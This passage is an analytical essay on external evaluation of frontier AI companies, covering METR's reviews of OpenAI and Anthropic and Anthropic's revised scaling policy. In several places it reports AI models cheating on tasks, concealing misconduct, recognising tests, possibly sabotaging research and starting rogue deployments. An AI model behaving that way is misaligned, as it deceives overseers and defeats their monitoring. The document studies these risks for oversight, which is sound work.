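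OpenAI limited recommendations to those that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve how the company elicited or measured dangerous capabilities, and were feasible within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR (2025) did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It received an early draft of OpenAI's paper on the experiments, a detailed description of the training data, and records of tests on a fine-tuned version of o4-mini. It met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions, then submitted 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI shared these with its researchers and its Safety Advisory Group.

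OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations and explained why it had not adopted the others. METR counted eight, including five of the six urgent ones. The difference may come from the remaining urgent recommendation, which METR considered only partly addressed. Among other changes, OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version of an important biology test and added training data that resembled the test more closely. Outside advice changed the experiments before OpenAI released the model, and readers could see much of what METR had asked for and how OpenAI had responded.

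OpenAI only partly addressed METR's recommendation about the policy itself, which was to set clear criteria for deciding that a model had reached the High threshold, such as which expert scores the model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it used a "holistic process" covering test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

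This gap was serious because the High threshold determines when OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards before release. METR could help OpenAI measure the model's abilities more accurately, but it could not check whether OpenAI had set the threshold at a sensible level or had changed it.

OpenAI also asked METR to make one change to its published account, which was to remove a reference to differences between the early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. The reference was part of METR's discussion of these criteria, and OpenAI considered the draft confidential. METR removed the reference, disclosed the "material edit", and said that its conclusions had not changed. A company has good reason to want its reviewers to keep drafts private, but this edit removed evidence about the issue on which METR was least satisfied.

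### The Frontier Risk Report pilot

Testing one model before release shows little about how a company uses AI internally, where staff may work with more capable, unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies rather than individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited reasoning. Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the technology was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests of public models, published research, and the findings of a separate exercise in which a METR employee worked inside Anthropic.

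METR wrote a private report for each company before preparing the public one. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. A week before planned publication, METR sent the companies a draft of the public report to notify them, without asking for their approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

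The four companies could withhold particular facts from the public report, but none had a right to approve it or veto METR's overall judgment. This was an improvement over the earlier arrangements with OpenAI. METR also saw the withheld facts before it reached its judgment, so it could tell readers whether they mattered. It stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

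But METR disclosed that the companies could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Redactions removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, without any note.

A company could also leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, so one that disliked its private report could have withdrawn without any public sign that it had taken part. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether others started. This affects how to interpret the result, because the companies with the most to hide would have had the strongest reason to leave.

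METR admitted that its dependence on good working relationships with companies affected the pilot. This dependence was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it made METR slower to challenge redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. METR said it still stood by its claims and conclusions, and it called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public in future assessments.

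Leaving out weak and marginal claims is normal editing, though the report could become slightly too favorable if METR applied that standard more strictly to criticism than to praise. The lack of comparisons was probably a bigger loss for readers. METR had seen non-public information from four competitors, so it was unusually well placed to say which of them managed internal AI worst. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rank companies without seeing such information.

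One reader commented under the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The pilot's terms support this, because a company could leave without public embarrassment, while METR would have lost its access. But METR had some bargaining power, since it persuaded four of the largest developers to give up the right of approval that OpenAI had previously insisted on.

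That concession did not apply to ordinary evaluations. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team again had to approve the report, and OpenAI again had the legal right to block some conclusions. METR had better access than in 2025. It had the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, and updated answers to the main questions from the pilot.

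METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's policy, but METR's own main test contributed little to that judgment. The test estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable and based its judgment partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

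OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to conceal misconduct. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught these incidents and that the company had shared them. But it warned that if future models appeared to misbehave less often, they might only have become better at avoiding detection. METR said a conventional test before release could not show whether this had happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

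## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic adopted a new RSP that no longer implied it would stop on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this wording. It describes what every developer should do to keep risk low and, separately, what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do.

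Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

### Plans and recommendations

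Version 3.0 covers four kinds of danger. For each, Anthropic lists its own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
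| Helping expert-backed teams to make new weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Extend the ASL-3 safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against states |
| Sabotage by models that companies rely on heavily, for instance to train later models | Report on the models' abilities and behavior, and on how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
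| Automating the work of large, top-tier research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, and assess models' alignment | Make a strong argument covering state-backed users, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

The biggest retreat concerns protection against theft by states. Anthropic used to commit to security against state-level attackers but now only recommends it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. The assessment also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

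Anthropic also removed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. Its models might soon have crossed that threshold, which would have required Anthropic to make a case about the risks from misalignment, though its new risk reports may address some of the same risks. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy too, along with cyberattacks, which it had only been investigating. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals. Six months later, OpenAI paused some training partly because of a model's cyber abilities.

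### The remaining promises to delay

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors and involve "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defined these as models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument, it also promises to delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if this would cost no more than it cost the competitor, but it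 does not promise to delay anything to do so.

These conditions are hard to meet. The first promise requires clear evidence about competitors' future models and the second requires strong evidence about their safeguards, but companies know little about their rivals' unreleased work. Neither promise applies when several developers are close in capability and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic expected. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, saw this part of the policy mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and thought it would do little good or harm.

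### The Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and government policy. Anthropic must report whether it has met these goals and set new ones when it meets them. The goals are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic can change them, but it says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it failed to reach them.

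Some of the early goals were easy to meet. By April, Anthropic had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, which required only starting them, and had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It then set more detailed goals for the research projects.

Another, more demanding goal was for Anthropic's own testers to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic was only moderately confident it would succeed. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it built an automated system for this and met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. This supports the idea that a public goal can produce useful work without a threat to stop development, although Anthropic both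 set the test and judged the result.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must describe the evidence about what the models can do, its safeguards, and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose important departures from the practices in its previous report. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, for example, includes a limitations section on whether models might recognize tests more often than the company believes.

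A Risk Report can conclude that the risk is high without requiring a pause, unlike the assessments under the old policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The changes to the policy's threshold for automated research matter most, because that threshold also determines when the promises to delay apply.

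Version 3.1, in April, clarified that a doubling of progress meant progress in AI abilities, not in researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is if AI progress reaches double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much AI help, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. This second test would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. Anthropic reasons that progress would then probably continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the test depends on the company's own estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without automation,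 which outsiders can hardly check.

In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model now has to substitute for world-leading specialists, rather than just significantly help a team. But the weapons now only need to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, whereas the previous threshold required far worse harm.

Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. Anthropic had cited the wider access as a check on excessive redaction. In return, it must now disclose each redaction in the public version.

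Anthropic also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy did not require a pause. The company called the first version of this change, made in April, a clarification. The addition changes little, since a company is always free to pause.

### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision since February 2025. Speaking for himself, he gave somewhat different reasons from Anthropic's. He mainly wanted to correct flaws in the policy's design. He also did not see the race as a coordination problem, because he thought some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity.

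His argument begins with a "grey zone", in which a company can no longer show that a model's risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high. Anthropic had reached this zone in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results. By the time those studies finished, more powerful models were available.

The old policy placed the burden of proof on Anthropic, so its requirements applied from the start of the grey zone. Karnofsky thought that a company that paused at that point would convince hardly anyone and look deluded, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argued that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so a company that had fallen behind would have less influence over regulation.

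The policy only loosely defined the safeguards required above ASL-3, but people generally understood them to include protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

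Anthropic supported this point with RAND's judgment that Level 5, RAND's highest security level, is not currently possible. But the security standard Anthropic moved into its recommendations is roughly Level 4, so RAND's judgment doesn't show that the abandoned standard was impossible. Karnofsky may still have been right that Anthropic could not reach it in time.

Karnofsky then described how these requirements affected Anthropic's assessments. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to slow down or stop, at great cost and, he thought, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. This pressure matters to anyone relying on a company's judgment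 of its own models. His account of it helps his case for the revision, but it is also embarrassing for an employee to disclose.

Karnofsky concluded that a policy should set ambitious but achievable targets. He compared this to running, where trying for a personal record produces a better time than trying for a world record. In his experience, the old policy had worked mostly because everyone at Anthropic knew that the leadership had publicly adopted a goal, and much less because of the threat to stop training. He wanted the largest reduction in risk for a given cost to the business. Meeting such targets can't establish that the remaining risk is acceptable, and he did not claim it could. He thought no voluntary policy could reliably keep the risk low.

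Karnofsky's support for the change carries some weight because he had helped develop and pitch the 2023 template. He had promoted conditional pauses, tried to run a policy based on them, and decided that they were doing harm. His support does not show that METR agreed with him. It also does not show that joining Anthropic changed his mind, because the template had always allowed for competitors. Even Habryka, one of the revision's harshest critics, said that Karnofsky had consistently described a weaker commitment than others at Anthropic did. Still, Karnofsky was an employee with a family financial interest in the company, judging whether to release it from a potentially very expensive promise.

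### What happened to the escape clause

Anthropic did not use an escape clause to abandon the pause commitment. It replaced the policy that contained the clause.

By then Anthropic had broadened its 2023 exception for extreme emergencies. Under version 2.0, as Williams and Freund note, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. The other developer's conduct also had to pose a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government for regulation. This exception was much closer to the clause in ARC Evals' template than the 2023 one had been.

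Anthropic did not claim to have met the conditions of either clause. It said the situation it feared had not arisen, and Karnofsky did not think current systems posed a high catastrophic risk. The company therefore never had to say that its scaling was unsafe, which is what ARC Evals had wanted a developer to do before continuing to scale.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed to use the exception, but decided that this would leave staff with two incompatible sets of goals. He also doubted that using the exception would alarm anyone. He thought other developers would instead learn that a company could drop its commitments once they became inconvenient.

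Some of the clause's requirements survive in the new policy. If Anthropic decides that the risk across the industry is high, and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that other developers pose similar risks anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These duties are more public than those in ARC Evals' clause. But Anthropic no longer has to exhaust the alternatives, and it can pass a dangerous threshold before any competitor does. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards that it might raise, instead of strong ones that it might lower.

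### The charge of broken promises

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes widely on AI, collected many of the criticisms in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thought Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its commitments, and that it was better to do so early than just before releasing a dangerous model. But he argued that people had relied on those commitments and that breaking them made future cooperation harder, both between companies and with governments.

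Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend its policy, so the dispute is partly about what its staff had led people to expect. Hubinger had earlier scolded a critic for saying it was unclear when the company would pause, quoting the passage on pausing and calling its conditions "very clear". After the revision, he said he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. His earlier comments can be read that way, though it is hardly the natural reading.

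Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP would keep the company from backing out of its commitments later. Some said the company was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it fell short. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, thought Anthropic had also used the apparent firmness of its commitments to dismiss critics and recruit people worried about safety. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the new policy, largely accepted the criticism of the company's earlier statements. He wrote that he and many colleagues had presented the commitments as far more binding than they were, and called this poor judgment.

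Habryka wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he thought the old policy was unworkable and that stopping merely to comply with it would be a mistake. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied to TIME that the company had made a U-turn. He said that stopping training models while competitors were "blazing ahead" would not help anyone.

Mowshowitz objected most strongly to the company's continued use of the word "commitment". He thought its plans were statements of intent, and that outsiders could now only decide how far to trust its leaders. He also saw a problem for evaluation organizations such as METR and Apollo Research. They had developed tests that could show whether a policy's conditions had been met, but Anthropic had shown that the promised response might not follow.

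Williams and Freund were more favorable. They disliked the change at first, because they thought a pause would have been a credible warning and would have drawn more attention than a report that admitted high risk while justifying a release. But they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they came to think that honesty about its constraints was better than a promise it would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports' coverage of internal models. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They thought the company could at least have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its Roadmap goals.

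### METR's response

Chris Painter, who had helped write the 2023 template, was now speaking for METR. In press comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he said Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He took this as further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI, but he liked the emphasis on open risk reporting and public safety goals.

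Painter also told TIME that he was concerned about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger might increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Under the old policy, a model reaching a threshold could set off that alarm. Karnofsky's grey zone partly answers this concern, because it suggests that the thresholds were never as clear as the template implied. But even when a threshold was vague, Anthropic had to explain why it thought a model was below it.

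Painter criticized the loss of the template's central mechanism but did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. His restraint is consistent with METR's general caution about sweeping judgments of companies, though he may also have agreed with part of the change. Karnofsky had received private feedback on previews of the policy but did not name who gave it, and Anthropic did not mention METR in its announcement. METR may have given advice, but it had no formal power over the decision.

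### The delay in November

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic voluntarily slowed down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that developers had to slow down enough to proceed safely. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

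Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It might extend the delay in January if it was not satisfied with its progress, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also planned to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on improving later models. Amodei suggested that the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

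It is unclear whether the delay had anything to do with the RSP. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy that month, but neither Lotz nor Nolan attributes the delay to the policy. Anthropic was also under pressure from critics. More than 100 of them had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

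The delay is evidence against the most cynical prediction, that Anthropic would never slow down once it had dropped the pledge. It is weaker evidence against Mowshowitz, who had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is not very long, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement. The rise also casts some doubt on Karnofsky's fear that a company slowing down alone would mainly help its competitors, though he had a much longer pause in mind.

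### Could a firmer commitment have survived?

Stricter wording would probably not have preserved the pledge. Version 1.0 was already explicit about pausing, but the board could still change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Tougher safeguards would have made the pledge harder to keep and given Anthropic more reason to amend it. The pledge also had little legal protection, because Anthropic deals with its legal obligations in separate documents.

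The commitment might have worked better under independent control. If an outside evaluator had decided whether models crossed the thresholds, Anthropic's staff would have faced less of the pressure Karnofsky described. Anthropic instead relieved that pressure by removing the consequences of an unwelcome finding. But an evaluator could not have made the security goals achievable, so it would eventually have had to insist on a pause of perhaps several years while competitors continued. A nonprofit that depends on companies for access could hardly have enforced such a pause. A regulator with authority over all the developers would have had a better chance.

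A more modest promise could have been easier to keep, such as a delay of fixed length that an outside body could extend. Anthropic's delay in November was bearably short, but the company alone decided when to start it and can decide when to end it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, but the trust still cannot veto changes to the policy itself.

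## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR helped design Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy and depends on the company for access to unreleased models, so it has reasons to soften its public criticism of Anthropic. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. These reviews are the best available evidence of whether a close collaborator will disagree openly with a developer.

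### The rules on external review

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its RSP in February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment. The policy's section on external review covers how Anthropic selects reviewers, when they start work, what they can see, and what a review should contain. Anthropic must obtain a review only in narrow circumstances, and it chooses the reviewer.

Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewer, and Anthropic must brief the trust regularly. The approval power could stop Anthropic from choosing an undemanding reviewer, although the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

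METR's reviews have happened mostly because Anthropic was willing to have METR take part, and only in small part because of these rules. The first two reviews began before version 3.0 took effect. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, and thought it should at least request one next time.

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic first tried this kind of review in 2025, as practice for obligations it might later take on. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk very low but not fully negligible. Karnofsky was one of the four authors, so METR was reviewing a former adviser's work.

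The pilot covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic considered nine forms of sabotage, such as planting hidden flaws in code to help later models or deliberately doing poor work on safety research. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

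METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared on the same day, October 28. METR had received the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the ASL-4 autonomy threshold. It also had permission to discuss an early version of the model with Apollo Research, which had tested it.

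METR gave Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5. It published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's beliefs and the company's answers.

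METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them. Anthropic first said the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, reported that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is the clearest case of METR's questions correcting a factual claim, although Anthropic discovered the problem itself.

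METR had to rely on Anthropic for other facts too. Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models helped show that the new model was not dramatically more capable, but METR could not directly verify them. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitoring systems on its own collection of misbehavior by AI models. It dropped the idea after Anthropic's researchers, who may well have been right, helped persuade it that the examples did not match what the monitors were meant to detect.

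METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. For example, a model might recognize a test without writing anything about it. METR considered this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities.

Anthropic changed its report considerably during the review. METR raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier draft of its review, and 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new, in the published version. Anthropic also accepted METR's suggestion to tell readers what kind of evidence about differences between the models it had redacted. Anthropic had the right to check METR's text before publication but did not change it.

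### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6, again concluding that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low but not negligible. It gave METR the five passages it had redacted from the public report, a draft of its stress-testing team's review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but criticized the reasoning more strongly than it had in the pilot. It had two main objections.

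The first concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's evidence that the model had no dangerous goals came partly from artificial scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. Anthropic argued that generating new scenarios for each run largely dealt with the problem. METR expected that models could still recognize the scenarios as artificial. It also knew of misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, though its methods for the two models differed. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment.

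METR's second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three of them had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them, but classed this as a minor issue. That rating seems lenient, since the original answers would have supported a rather different summary.

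METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That is reasonable evidence, but Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model.

METR sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25, and Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. The revision let METR remove two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had considered mainly reinforcement learning as a source of misalignment, although earlier stages of training might also produce it. METR published reviews of both versions and recommended that people read the review of the original. This is good practice, because the second review alone would have made Anthropic look more careful than it had been before METR's feedback.

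METR softened some of its objections for reasons that readers cannot examine. It had been dissatisfied with the evidence on whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic told METR privately that its automated scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

Anthropic also told METR privately about methodological problems in its test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more suspicious that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

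Anthropic could have vetoed this entire review, although it let METR say publicly that a review was under way. It used its powers only to have METR change one minor point so that it revealed less about how training had changed between models. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

### Inadequate evidence for a correct conclusion

METR published its harshest review on May 8, 2026. It covered the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field was very low. METR again received non-public materials, and it used some information from its earlier review.

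METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Most of its criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. It also criticized how Anthropic framed the survey, and pointed to its own earlier research, which showed how hard it is to get accurate answers to this kind of question. It concluded that the results provided little information about the overall risk.

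In its summary, Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer to a question as a negative one. The mistake was small and could easily have been careless, but it favored the company's conclusion, and one answer matters more when few people have responded.

The overall argument had a more serious problem. METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. If a model did most of a researcher's coding but still needed a person to choose the experiments, employees could truthfully say that it had not replaced anyone, even while the company was developing more dangerous models much faster than before. A survey about full automation could therefore miss much of the danger.

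METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied solely on the evidence in the original report. METR accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the necessary research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields since its release.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but told readers that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. A reviewer that mainly wanted to please Anthropic could have published only the agreement. The criticism matters for later models because the same weak method could produce the same reassuring answer about a dangerous model. Some of METR's better evidence became available only after the release. Nobody outside the company could have reported what an unreleased model had automated inside it.

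METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report and wrote an updated review to cover the expected changes. In the updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the support for the conclusion inadequate and again recommended that people read its original review.

METR also asked Anthropic for larger, better-designed surveys and for other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. By August, Anthropic's private report included such early-warning figures, though it is unclear whether METR's advice was the reason.

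### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document. Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had not detected. It also included Claude's review of this assessment.

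METR reviewed this section on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their work "relatively lightweight" because they had used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the company's argument made sense, but had no other non-public material to compare it with. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. In response to the company's comments, METR made minor changes to wording and method but did not change its conclusions. The reviewers had started under old terms and expected different ones in future.

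METR had much better access for its November 5 review of the section on automated research. Anthropic shared the private report and extensive other data. METR used the same access for its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which it published the same day.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review too, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

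The disagreement concerns a threshold that Anthropic's policy sets at a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private report was less definite than its public statement, which described a speedup "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

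The two versions do not literally contradict each other. Anthropic's best estimate, 1.97, was below two, and Brinsa reported that the company thought it more likely too high than too low, so Anthropic had some reason for the public wording. But 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below two, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. Anthropic told the public that it thought the figure was below two without saying how close its estimate was. Publishing "roughly two" would hardly have helped a competitor more than "not yet by a factor of 2" did.

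The omission mattered because readers in August would have concluded that Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, which depend on this threshold, were not yet relevant. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This was closer to METR's view, though METR's work did not necessarily cause the change. Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and relied on the public version.

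The review also came out almost four months after the date it applied to. Anthropic had been free to use those models and develop better ones throughout that time.

### How much the disagreements prove

METR's record is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic had simply captured it. In May, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Whatever METR feared about losing access, Anthropic gave it more three months later, and METR used that access to question a judgment with direct consequences under the company's policy.

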